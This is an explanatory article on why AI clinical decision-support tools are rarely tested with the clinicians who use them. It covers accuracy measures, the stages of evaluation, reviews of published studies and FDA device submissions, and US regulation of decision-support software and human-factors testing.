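# Human-centred evaluation of AI clinical decision support: why it is often missing and how that affects adoption

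## What AI decision support is and how it is tested

Clinical decision support is information or advice about an individual patient that reaches a clinician at or near the moment of a decision. In AI decision support, the advice comes from a model fitted to data from earlier patients. It may be a probability of sepsis, a mark on an X-ray or a written comment on a treatment plan. Developers usually test such a model by comparing its output with what happened to past patients. This comparison doesn't measure whether a doctor or nurse can use the output, how long that takes or whether patients do better. Human-centred evaluation tests a tool with the people who will use it, in their real or realistically simulated work, and measures what they do with it. Few AI tools that perform well on stored data have been shown to benefit patients, and Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting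 guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, list neglect of human-centred evaluation among the proposed reasons.

### What counts as a decision-support tool

Some definitions of clinical decision support are broader than others. Bayor, Li and colleagues, in *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)*, include paper guidelines and decision aids. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, set five conditions: the system's output concerns a specific patient, bears on a decision, appears at or near the point of care, goes to a clinician and depends on AI methods. The AI condition excludes a large, older family of software that applies fixed rules or equations, such as reminders that a vaccination is due. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision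 Support in Primary Care*, made the same distinction. Of the 24 studies of real-world use that met their criteria, 14 concerned rule-based tools and 10 concerned systems with a component learned from data or past cases.

One of those 10 tools examines photographs of the back of the eye for signs of glaucoma. Two Australian general practices used it, and the general practitioner received its report during the consultation. The practices recruited 414 people, but the software could analyse images from only 277 of them.

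The Epic Sepsis Model is a risk predictor. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, sells it to hospitals to give early warning of sepsis, which is organ failure set off by an infection. Version 2 calculates a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes for each patient in the emergency department or on a ward, and triggers an alert when the score reaches a threshold.

A language-model adviser works on free text. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, built one that reads the notes of cancer patients on immunotherapy. It checks for six side effects, proposes a severity grade for each and shows the supporting passages. Its users in the study were clinical trial staff rather than the treating doctors, which makes it a borderline case under the definition by Naye and colleagues. But an adviser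 for treating doctors would also read the record and leave the judgement to a person.

### Accuracy on past records

Retrospective validation tests a model on past patient records, with no clinician acting on its output. Most models produce a score, but a clinician has to decide whether to act, so someone must choose a threshold that turns the score into an alert or no alert. Each patient then falls into one of four groups. The table shows these groups for the Epic model at the University of Michigan, one of four health systems studied in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). That study used data from after the model went live, but the arithmetic is the same for past records. The counts are calculated from the published rates per 1,000 hospital encounters and rounded.

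| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (score 14 or more) | 25 true positives (TP) | 163 false positives (FP) | 188 |
| No alert (score below 14) | 16 false negatives (FN) | 796 true negatives (TN) | 812 |
| Total | 41 | 959 | 1,000 |

Three measures come straight from the table:

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Here it is 25/41, or about 60%.
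- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of patients without the condition whom the tool leaves alone. Here it is 796/959, or 83%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct. Here it is 25/188, or 13%, a figure that depends on how common sepsis is as well as on the model.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it:

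AUROC = P(score with condition > score without condition), with ties counting as half.

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The Michigan data held 1,345 encounters with sepsis and 31,297 without. The AUROC was 0.82, so in a random pair of one encounter with sepsis and one without, the model would give the sepsis case the higher score about 82% of the time. At the other three health systems, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92.

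AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) shows this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91 in 894 women. Dividing every probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk. Researchers therefore also check calibration, meaning whether the estimated probabilities match the observed proportions.

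The AUROC also does not show where to set the threshold, which is a medical choice about which errors are worse. Operating on everyone with a 10% or higher risk of malignancy means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, and clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds for ADNEX from 5% to 40%. A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the Epic model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful.

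Test results also depend on where the patient records come from. Internal validation uses patients from the same population as the development data, often by holding back a random part of it. External validation uses patients from another place, period or setting, and performance is often lower. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 at three sites for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled external validation studies covering 922,754 patients or encounters and found an AUROC of 0.65.

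### Usability, and the two meanings of "effectiveness"

None of these measures involves a user. The international standard on usability, ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), defines it as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a product, in a particular context, with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is the accuracy and completeness with which users achieve their goals. For a sepsis alert, that might be whether the nurse who receives it assesses the right patient and finishes every step of the assessment. Efficiency is the resources used in relation to the result, chiefly time and effort but also money and materials. Satisfaction is how far the user's physical, cognitive and emotional responses meet the user's needs and expectations.

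ISO treats usability as an outcome of use, not an attribute of the product. The same alert could be usable in an intensive care unit, where a nurse has few patients, and nearly useless on a night ward, where one nurse has many. Inspecting the screen therefore cannot establish usability, and a retrospective validation is even less able to, because it involves no users.

In medicine, however, "effectiveness" usually means whether a treatment or service improves patients' health in ordinary practice. A tool can be effective in one sense but not the other. A nurse may respond to every sepsis alert correctly, quickly and without irritation, yet patients may be no better off because the doctors had already started antibiotics. The phrase "effect on patients" avoids the confusion. For this reason, Jain and colleagues treat accuracy, changes in care, clinician efficiency and patient outcomes separately,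 and do not assume that a gain in one produces a gain in another.

### The stages of evaluation

Drug developers move from laboratory work through small safety trials to large comparative ones. In 2020, *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* proposed that medical AI could follow a similar structure. Vasey and colleagues also compare early clinical studies of AI with phase 1 and 2 drug trials, and large efficacy trials with phase 3, but they add that the field has no agreed names for its stages. The table shows a common sequence of stages.

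| Stage | What happens | Question it can answer | Does a clinician use the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | Researchers run the model on stored data | Does the model separate patients with and without the condition, here and elsewhere? | No |
| Silent running | The model scores current patients and the output stays hidden | Does it work on live local data, and how many alerts would it send? | No |
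| Simulation | Clinicians work through test cases with the tool | Can they use it, how long does it take, and do their judgements change? | Yes, with no effect on care |
| Small live study | A few clinicians use it in real care | Is it safe, does it fit the work, and what needs changing? | Yes |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides who works with the tool | Does care or health improve compared with usual practice? | Yes |
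| Monitoring after rollout | Staff track accuracy, use and harm | Does the tool still work as patients and practice change? | Yes |

A tool does not have to go through every stage of testing before hospitals use it. According to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model by August 2025, but the multicentre external validation by Wong and colleagues did not appear until February 2026. That study measured accuracy and alert volume, but not how clinicians responded to the alerts.

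A case from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto shows the value of silent running. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on a held-back fifth of the original data. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions while clinicians treated patients as usual. On these 523 new kidney observations, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

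The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC to only 0.51. The main cause was the image files. The training images were processed JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85, and the retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. Testing on the stored records alone could not have revealed the fault, because it came from a difference between the old and new images.

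According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, silent running can also reveal late or missing inputs. It also lets a hospital estimate the number of alerts before any reach staff. Radiology services use it too. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports an evaluation in the UK's National Health Service that kept the software's findings from radiologists and used the results to choose settings and prepare the safety documents. The practice has several names, including shadow mode and silent deployment, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes its methods as not yet standardised.

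A silent trial cannot show whether a tool changes workload or clinical decisions, because nobody acts on its output. Researchers can still do human-centred work alongside the trial. Kwong and colleagues asked families about their attitudes to AI and timed people using the application. Without training, these users obtained a prediction in under a minute on average.

Simulation tests a tool with its users without exposing patients to its errors. Gallifant and colleagues tested their tool for detecting side effects in notes at three of the stages. On 263 past notes, it scored an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current side effects. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV, and Van Calster and colleagues rate it poorly because it neither rewards correct probabilities nor accounts for how serious different errors are. Over three months of silent running on 884 notes, the tool scored 0.72 for current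 events and 0.79 for past ones. The size of the drop is hard to judge because the silent-running scores also cover severity, cause and certainty.

Then 17 trial staff reviewed 20 notes in a randomised crossover study, each working both with and without the tool. Median time per note fell from 428 to 242 seconds. The odds of a completely correct annotation rose by 45%, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. Accuracy on severity grades alone did not clearly improve. In ISO's terms, the study found a large gain in efficiency and a smaller, less certain one in effectiveness. It could not measure an effect on patients.

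Simulations leave out much of what happens on a ward, and Vasey and colleagues warn that even thorough testing beforehand will miss problems that appear only in live use. Their guideline, DECIDE-AI, covers small live studies, in which decisions affect patients. It treats clinicians as study participants alongside patients, because a user's experience can change the result. It also lets the team modify the tool between rounds, provided the changes are safe and reported. A comparison group is optional, since such studies are generally too small to prove a benefit.

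Proving that a tool helps patients usually takes a randomised trial. Once a score triggers a phone call or a blood test, the tool is part of an intervention, and accuracy figures cannot show whether that intervention helps. Five of the six randomised trials that Jain and colleagues found allocated whole groups, such as clinics, rather than individual patients. This makes clinicians less likely to carry habits learned with the tool over to patients in the comparison group. The result reflects the combined effect of the model, its alert, the training and the expected staff response. Where randomisation is impractical, hospitals can compare sites as they introduce the tool at different times, although other changes at those sites may distort the result.

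Monitoring after rollout checks for drift, a change in performance as patients, records or practice change. But a tool that works can appear to fail, as Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) describe in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*. Suppose that, in the Michigan table, early treatment stopped 10 of the 25 correctly flagged patients from developing sepsis. The records would count those 10 as false alarms. Sensitivity would seem to fall from about 60% to 48% and PPV from 13% to 8%, even though the model had not changed and patients were better off. A team watching only those two numbers might switch the tool off. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend study designs that separate the effect of the intervention from drift, and add that interviews and observation can help explain how staff use the output.

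## How often evaluations include clinicians

Most evidence on how often researchers test AI tools with clinicians comes from literature reviews and from the documents behind regulatory approval. The reviewers selected their material in different ways. Some counted tests in live care, some counted studies of clinicians' opinions, and others looked for records of what clinicians did with the AI's advice. Because of these differences, one review can report 5% and another 20% without either being wrong.

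Four of the reviews concern AI in clinical care. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) covered health care as a whole. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) covered emergency departments. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (Gupta, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) covered patients with that condition, most of them on ventilators. Naye and colleagues covered primary care.

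| Review | Search period | Records found | Included | What a study needed for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | January 2017 to April 2026 | 43,394 | 275 | A link to care quality or safety, and a pass through several keyword filters |
| Saleem and colleagues | January 2015 to February 2025 | 194 | 23 | A report on the implementation, integration or performance of an AI tool in an emergency department |
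| Gupta and colleagues | Up to January 2025 | 5,987 | 6 | A comparison with a control group in real care, on an outcome other than accuracy |
| Naye and colleagues | Up to June 2025 | 4,074, plus 12 from other searches | 11 | A comparison of clinicians using an AI tool with usual care or a non-AI tool |

### Live tests and tests with users

Saleem and colleagues had enough information to classify 20 of the 23 emergency-medicine studies by type of evaluation, and some fit more than one type. Seven relied on past records alone, eight ran the tool in live care or tested it on patients as they arrived, one used simulation, two followed a tool after rollout, and four were human-centred or perception-based. The search required a term for implementation as well as terms for AI, decision support and emergency care, so papers that only described a new model were less likely to be included. A broader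 search would probably have found a larger share of studies without users.

The four human-centred studies have little in common. In one, researchers asked what would help or hinder adoption before any tool was in use. In another, clinicians hoped that AI support in general would make care more consistent but worried about opaque models and the loss of clinical intuition. The other two studies looked at actual tools. Emergency physicians and radiology residents both found software that reads chest X-rays easy to use, but they disagreed about how well it performed. A study of RAPIDx AI, which helps doctors assess suspected heart attacks, covered 12 Australian emergency departments and found that residents and interns faced the greatest barriers to using it.

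A strict count would be two rather than four, because the other two studies collected opinions about AI in general and did not test a tool. Some studies in other categories also involved users. In the simulation, 14 physicians at two Japanese emergency departments worked through written cases with a tool that predicts aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. They raised concerns about too many alerts and disruption to their work. In one of the two studies after rollout, researchers interviewed 16 clinicians about an alert for older patients at risk of falling. With only 20 studies, moving one to another category changes the result by five percentage points.

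One study of a tool for ordering scans measured clinicians' behaviour closely, although the reviewers do not list it as human-centred. The tool suggested standard wording for the reason for each order, so that the hospital could score whether the scan was appropriate. The share of orders without a score fell from 81% to 45%. Clinicians took an average of 24 seconds to deal with each alert triggered by a low score, and they changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders in response to an alert. Measuring only the share of scored orders would have shown the improvement, but not that the alerts had almost no effect on which scans clinicians requested.

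About a third of the studies with information on implementation included a formal usability assessment. Few used a standard instrument such as the System Usability Scale, a ten-question survey whose results researchers can compare across products. Saleem and colleagues did not grade the studies' quality, so their figures show what kinds of evaluation exist but not how well researchers carried them out.

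### Records of what clinicians did

Xu and colleagues checked 275 records for workflow or process measures, such as how often clinicians accept or override alerts, how long they take to act and how much extra documentation they do. They found such a measure in 13 records (4.7%). Another 249 described a real-world setting or deployment but had no verified measure of this kind.

That denominator includes 169 reviews, which do not test tools themselves, and 106 original studies. If all 13 records with a workflow measure were original studies, the share among them would be 12%, compared with 4.7% of all records. Even 12% is low, given that 62 of the 106 were prospective or randomised. Studies with these designs can still fail to record how staff responded to the tool.

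Automated rules excluded most of the records. After removing duplicates, the team had 27,665 records, and a first set of rules excluded 10,246. A program then checked the titles and abstracts of the other 17,419 for five groups of terms, such as those for patient safety or diagnosis, and kept records that matched at least three groups. Requiring only two would have left 5,564 papers to screen by hand, more than the team's maximum of 3,000. The cut-off therefore reflects how many papers the reviewers could screen as well as the papers' relevance.

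Manual screening reduced the remaining 1,378 records to 1,282, and a second set of rules reduced these to 377. These rules kept papers whose text mentioned prospective or randomised testing, deployment, costs or a review of other studies. They excluded any other paper, even if it compared a tool with clinicians. A final scoring step and the removal of a duplicate brought the total to 275.

These filters could have raised or lowered the 4.7%. Favouring papers on deployment should raise the share with workflow measures, while dropping papers that only compared a tool with clinicians may have removed some experiments in which doctors judged cases with and without help. The team also worked largely from titles and abstracts. It checked flagged records by hand, which catches false positives but misses measures that appeared only in the full text. One reviewer did most of the work, and the team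 did not calculate how often reviewers agreed. The 4.7% supports the fairly modest conclusion that, even in papers selected partly for their links to real care, researchers rarely mention clinicians' responses in the abstract.

The evidence from primary care doesn't have the same weakness, because two reviewers extracted data from each full paper. Naye and colleagues also used much stricter inclusion criteria. Clinicians had to be using the tool in practice, and the study had to compare the results with usual care or a non-AI system. The reviewers looked for three measures of clinicians' interaction with the tool (agreement with its output, overrides and reliance), but none of the 11 studies reported any of them.

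Eight of the 11 studies measured something about clinicians, such as the number of alerts, the length of appointments, prescribing, compliance with guidelines or attitudes. These outcomes can show whether practice changed, but not whether a clinician followed a particular piece of advice. Some of the tools improved parts of the care process, but the studies cannot show how often this happened because clinicians accepted the output. A finding of no effect is just as hard to interpret, because clinicians may have ignored good advice or followed advice that added nothing.

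In some cases it was unclear whether clinicians had used the tool at all. One study in the Netherlands tested software that helps general practitioners choose an antibiotic for urinary tract infections. The practices with access to it treated 3,422 patients after its introduction, but the researchers could be certain that doctors had used it for only 1,121 of them, about a third. Only six of the 11 studies gave the number of clinicians taking part, and four of those six gave no information about their age, sex or other characteristics.

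The review accepted only quantitative outcomes, so interviews and observation would not have counted, and it excluded studies that introduced the tool together with another intervention. All 11 studies came from North America or Europe. The finding of zero is therefore strong evidence about controlled comparisons in primary care, but weaker evidence about everything researchers have learned from clinicians there.

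Gupta and colleagues applied similar conditions to acute respiratory failure and kept six studies, about one in every thousand records they found. Two of the six assessed agreement between people and the computer and included or cited some evaluation of usability. One tested an online decision aid for people making choices on behalf of a patient on a ventilator, and the usability results came from those people rather than from doctors. The other surveyed physicians about a tool that predicts when a patient can come off the ventilator. Only a quarter of the intensive care physicians reported using it regularly, and another quarter seldom used it. The survey did not follow a recognised usability framework.

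The same review scored each of the six studies against the 17 AI-specific items of DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for small live studies. The median score was 3.5. One study described the people using the system, and none reported whether errors or malfunctions had occurred. Three were published between 2012 and 2019, before the guideline existed, so a low score partly reflects a change in expectations. The scores also measure only what was reported, and researchers may have observed users without writing it up.

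### Language models

Tests of language models involved even less clinical material in the first years after ChatGPT's launch. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies. The preprint version, *A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, reports that 5% of them used real patient care data. The rest used material such as medical examination questions or patient cases that clinicians had invented. Of all the studies, 44.5% tested medical knowledge, while only four looked at clinical note-taking.

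This review had much looser selection criteria than the others. The team searched two databases for papers from January 2022 to 19 February 2024, screened 749 and kept any that used a language model for a health care task and evaluated its performance. At least one human reviewer and the language model GPT-4 labelled each study from its title and abstract. Where their labels differed, the reviewers read the methods section and agreed on a final label. The review therefore represents the early literature as a whole well, including many papers that were not meant to test a product for clinicians.

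The 5% describes where the test material came from and doesn't directly measure who took part. Researchers can run a model on real hospital notes without involving clinicians, or watch doctors use a model on invented cases, which is a legitimate simulation. The share of human-centred evaluations could therefore be higher or lower than 5%. Accuracy was the most common measure, appearing in 95.4% of studies, while 4.6% examined what the reviewers call deployment considerations. None of the reviewers' seven categories of measures was specifically about clinicians' behaviour.

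Bedi and colleagues give an example of what such studies leave out. When one health system offered clinicians AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages, the clinicians used an average of 20% of them. Their burnout scores fell, but they saved no time. Accuracy tests on examination questions could not have measured any of this.

The review is now old for such a fast-moving subject. The crossover study in which Gallifant and colleagues timed 17 trial staff came out two years after its search ended. A newer review of one specialty, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found real patient data in 45 of 187 studies, or 24%. Another 48 did not give enough detail to tell, so the true share could be anywhere from 24% to 50%. The difference from the older review's 5% could come from the later date, the specialty or how the reviewers coded the studies.

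The emphasis on accuracy had hardly changed, with 94.1% of the eye studies focusing on it. About a third, 63 of the 187, compared a model's output with the performance of ophthalmologists. This comparison does not test what happens when a doctor uses the model, which is how decision-support tools are used in practice.

### Authorised devices

Published papers may understate how often manufacturers test their products with users, because some results may go unpublished. Some of this testing appears in the summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) releases when it authorises a medical device. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covers the summaries for radiology devices authorised from November 1995 to June 2024. Of the 717 devices with documents, 56 (8%) were tested with a human in the loop, meaning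 that a person operated the device or worked with its output. Some form of clinical testing appeared for 208 devices (29%) and prospective testing for 33 (5%). Only six devices had all three types of testing.

The 8% figure is striking because most of these products are meant for use by a person. It is also uncertain, because the summaries vary in completeness and may omit tests that companies carried out. Testing with a human in the loop is also a weaker requirement than human-centred evaluation. A study in which radiologists read stored scans with the software's help would meet it, even if nobody measured how the software affected the rest of their working day.

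Missing information can make percentages from these documents look better than they are. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices of all kinds cleared between 1995 and 2023, but study details were available for only 368. Six devices had been tested in randomised trials, which is 1.6% of those with study details but 0.9% of all 691. Another 53 devices had at least some prospective data, which is 17% of the 305 whose documents gave the method of data collection but 8% of the total. Both denominators are valid, but the smaller one leaves out devices with no stated method, and using the larger one means assuming those devices had no prospective data.

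Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues looked for evidence outside the FDA's files. They matched 1,357 AI devices, authorised up to 5 December 2025, with entries in the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and papers in PubMed. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices*, 2.5% of the devices, or about 34, were linked to a registered prospective trial. Twelve had posted results, and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

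AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of radiology devices had a registered trial. That is about three devices, compared with the 33 that had prospective testing in the FDA summaries. Both counts can be correct, because a company may describe a prospective test to the regulator without registering a trial. Matching devices to trials can also miss trials registered in another country or under a different product name. These figures measure clinical evidence more broadly, since neither the registry nor a count of patient outcomes shows how many trials recorded clinicians' use of the tool.

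The FDA's list held 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, up from the 950 that Sivakumar and colleagues counted through June 2024. Their 8% therefore leaves out the most recent products. Of the 1,430 devices, 1,376 went through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

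The FDA list matches the field of decision support only loosely. It includes software for managing and processing images, which may offer no advice about a patient. It can also leave out decision-support software, because US law can exempt such software from device regulation if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations themselves. A hospital may therefore use a tool that appears in none of these device counts, and any testing of that tool with clinicians would be documented only in published studies or the hospital's own records.

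## Why testing usually stops at the model

Researchers build a decision-support model from patient records, a company turns it into a product, a regulator may review it and a hospital buys it. Most of these groups have a good reason to check the model's accuracy, but far fewer have a duty, a budget or a career incentive to find out what clinicians do with the product.

### Stored records are easier to study than clinicians

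Research teams tend to start from the data they can get. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, argue that technical papers on medical AI mostly address narrow benchmark tasks, such as predicting death or length of stay in intensive care, chosen mainly because the data exist and the results are easy to score. MIMIC, a collection of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, is free to approved researchers, so a team can train a model and calculate its AUROC without contacting a ward. Another team can then test a new model on the same task, and reviewers can compare the scores directly. Studies of nurses using an alert are harder to compare because the staff, ward and outcome change from one study to the next.

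Convenient data can also lead to a model that nobody can use. Researchers often assume that a blood result is available as soon as a nurse takes the sample, although the laboratory reports it later. A model built this way can score well on past records but be unable to run in real time, because it needs results that are not yet available. Models that assess patients at fixed intervals can give a recovering patient and a deteriorating one the same prediction if their readings are identical at that moment, even though a doctor who had followed both would usually be able to tell them apart.

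In a perspective article, Sokol and colleagues argue plausibly that the incentive exists, but they did not survey journals or funders or measure how strong it is.

Field studies take longer than testing the model by itself. Kwong and colleagues spent almost five months on their first silent trial. Even a simulation uses a lot of staff time. At the unaided pace in the study by Gallifant and colleagues, one person needs more than two hours to go through the test notes once, and all the participants together need about 40 hours. A live study also needs ethics approval, a connection to the hospital's record system and training for staff on every shift.

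Even researchers who study how AI reaches the clinic mostly collect opinions. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 papers, published in 2022 and 2023, on putting AI decision support into practice. Twenty-two gathered the views of clinicians and other groups, while three assessed whether implementation was feasible. The review excluded usability studies and studies of health outcomes, so it does not cover all tests with users. Still, the result fits the idea that researchers do the easier project first, since an interview needs no working software.

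The interviews also give researchers little direct evidence of why the people who could pay for or require testing with users choose not to. In one of the reviews that Peek and colleagues summarise, 70% of the findings came from health care professionals, 7.7% from developers, 7.5% from managers and 3.4% from regulators and policymakers.

### Guidance for researchers

Guidelines could counter these incentives by making testing with clinicians routine. In *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, Evans, Bryant and colleagues examined 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising prediction models and the tools built on them. Nine contain no recommendations about health care professionals. Seven cover how people and AI interact, six cover acceptability or usability, and five cover effects on clinicians' behaviour,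 but only one of those five mentions effects on workflow and fatigue.

Most frameworks that mention clinicians treat them as end users, and only a minority as experts who could improve the tool. None recommends involving them in monitoring after rollout or in preparing the data, although a nurse or doctor may know that two hospitals record the same diagnosis differently. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care does cover software design, and warns developers against adding clinical input too late. Evans and colleagues searched up to September 2024 and excluded guidance for single specialties, so more detailed advice may exist in some fields.

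A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper should contain. Three of them match stages of evaluation that a tool may go through. TRIPOD+AI is for papers that develop or validate a model, DECIDE-AI is for small live studies, and CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. The table shows what authors should report about clinicians under each guideline, according to the analysis by Evans and colleagues.

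| Information about clinicians | TRIPOD+AI | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the intended users are | Yes | Yes, with their characteristics | Yes |
| Expertise or training they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How they interact with the AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the AI contributes to decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usability, including how users learn | No | Yes | No |
| Agreement with the tool and changes of mind | No | Yes | No |

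A team can therefore follow TRIPOD+AI in full without showing the tool to any of its intended users, as long as the paper describes them. That is reasonable for a paper about a model, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the checklist as a list of the work to be done. Evans and colleagues think this can happen where no guidance on methods exists. DECIDE-AI has the most detailed requirements, but it applies only after someone has decided to run a live study.

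Evidence on compliance is mixed. Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of Randomised Controlled Trials for Artificial Intelligence Interventions with the CONSORT-AI Reporting Guidelines*, checked 65 trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items, though only 10 trials mentioned using the guideline. By contrast, the respiratory-failure studies that Gupta and colleagues reviewed met few of the AI-specific items in DECIDE-AI, which require more detail about users. Because CONSORT-AI has no item on usability or overrides, a trial can comply fully without reporting whether clinicians followed the AI's advice.

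### What the US regulator requires

A company that wants to sell a tool in the United States must first work out whether it is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four criteria. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. In plain terms, the software must meet all of these conditions:

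1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern of repeated measurements, such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
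4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules. The software is still legally a device, but the company does not need to seek authorisation. The FDA gives examples of such tools and of small changes that would bring them back under its oversight.

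| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA continues to regulate |
|---|---|
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of an event in the next 24 hours, from the same data |
| A specific antibiotic, from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | The same advice from a tool that also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
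| A care pathway for chronic low back pain | A care pathway for acute back pain after an injury |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Risk of death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

Alarms for sepsis or stroke remain devices too, because they give a specific diagnostic output and support urgent decisions. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. The agency kept many of its earlier policies, so the firm does not consider the revision a fundamental deregulatory shift.

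The fourth criterion depends on how clinicians behave, yet a developer can usually meet it with documents. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, the data behind the algorithm and the results of validation studies. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the patient, including missing data. It briefly mentions that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to check that they meet the criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion because the developer has not disclosed the inputs, the details of the validation data or the variables that most influenced the advice, all of which can be checked without observing a doctor using the tool.

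The weakness of this approach is that a clinician who can review the reasons may not do so. The FDA describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, and adds that it increases when people must act quickly. Partly for that reason, it does not accept tools for urgent decisions under the fourth criterion. But a general practitioner with ten minutes per patient may also skip the explanation, even when the decision is not urgent. If the tool meets all four criteria, the company can sell it without FDA review, so no regulator will ask whether doctors read the explanation.

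### When the FDA expects tests with users

Companies whose tools are medical devices have more duties. US quality rules for manufacturers incorporate the international standard ISO 13485, under which design requirements must include usability. Human-factors testing of a device checks whether its intended users can operate it safely and effectively. In May 2026, the FDA published guidance on what human-factors evidence companies should submit. It began to apply the guidance on 1 August and explained the details at a public event on *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026).

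The company first asks whether it is modifying its own authorised device or reusing a similar interface. If so, it checks whether the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling have changed. If none has, a short statement is enough. If any has, or if the device is new, the company looks for critical tasks, broadly those in which a mistake could cause serious harm. If the device has critical tasks, or a modification affects them, the company weighs the complexity of the interface, its history of use and the existing safeguards to decide whether to submit new test results.

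| Category | What the company submits | Example from the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A conclusion and a short summary | A better algorithm for detecting gastrointestinal lesions, with no change to the interface |
| 2 | A detailed reason for not submitting a test with users | A larger reservoir for an implanted drug pump |
| 3 | A full report, including results of a test with users | A new touchscreen for programming the same pump |

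The example in category 1 is the most relevant to AI. A better detection algorithm may mark more lesions or different ones, so the doctor has to check and dismiss a different set of marks on the same screen. The company does not have to consider a change in the number of alerts at that step. A new model could therefore change a clinician's work considerably and still need only a short statement about its effect on users.

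The categories determine only what a company sends to the FDA. At the event, FDA staff stressed that a category 1 device must meet the same testing standard as a similar category 3 device. The manufacturer should keep its human-factors records in either case, but hospitals and researchers may never see them. This may be one reason the FDA's public summaries show so little testing with users. It also makes a company's private testing hard for buyers to judge.

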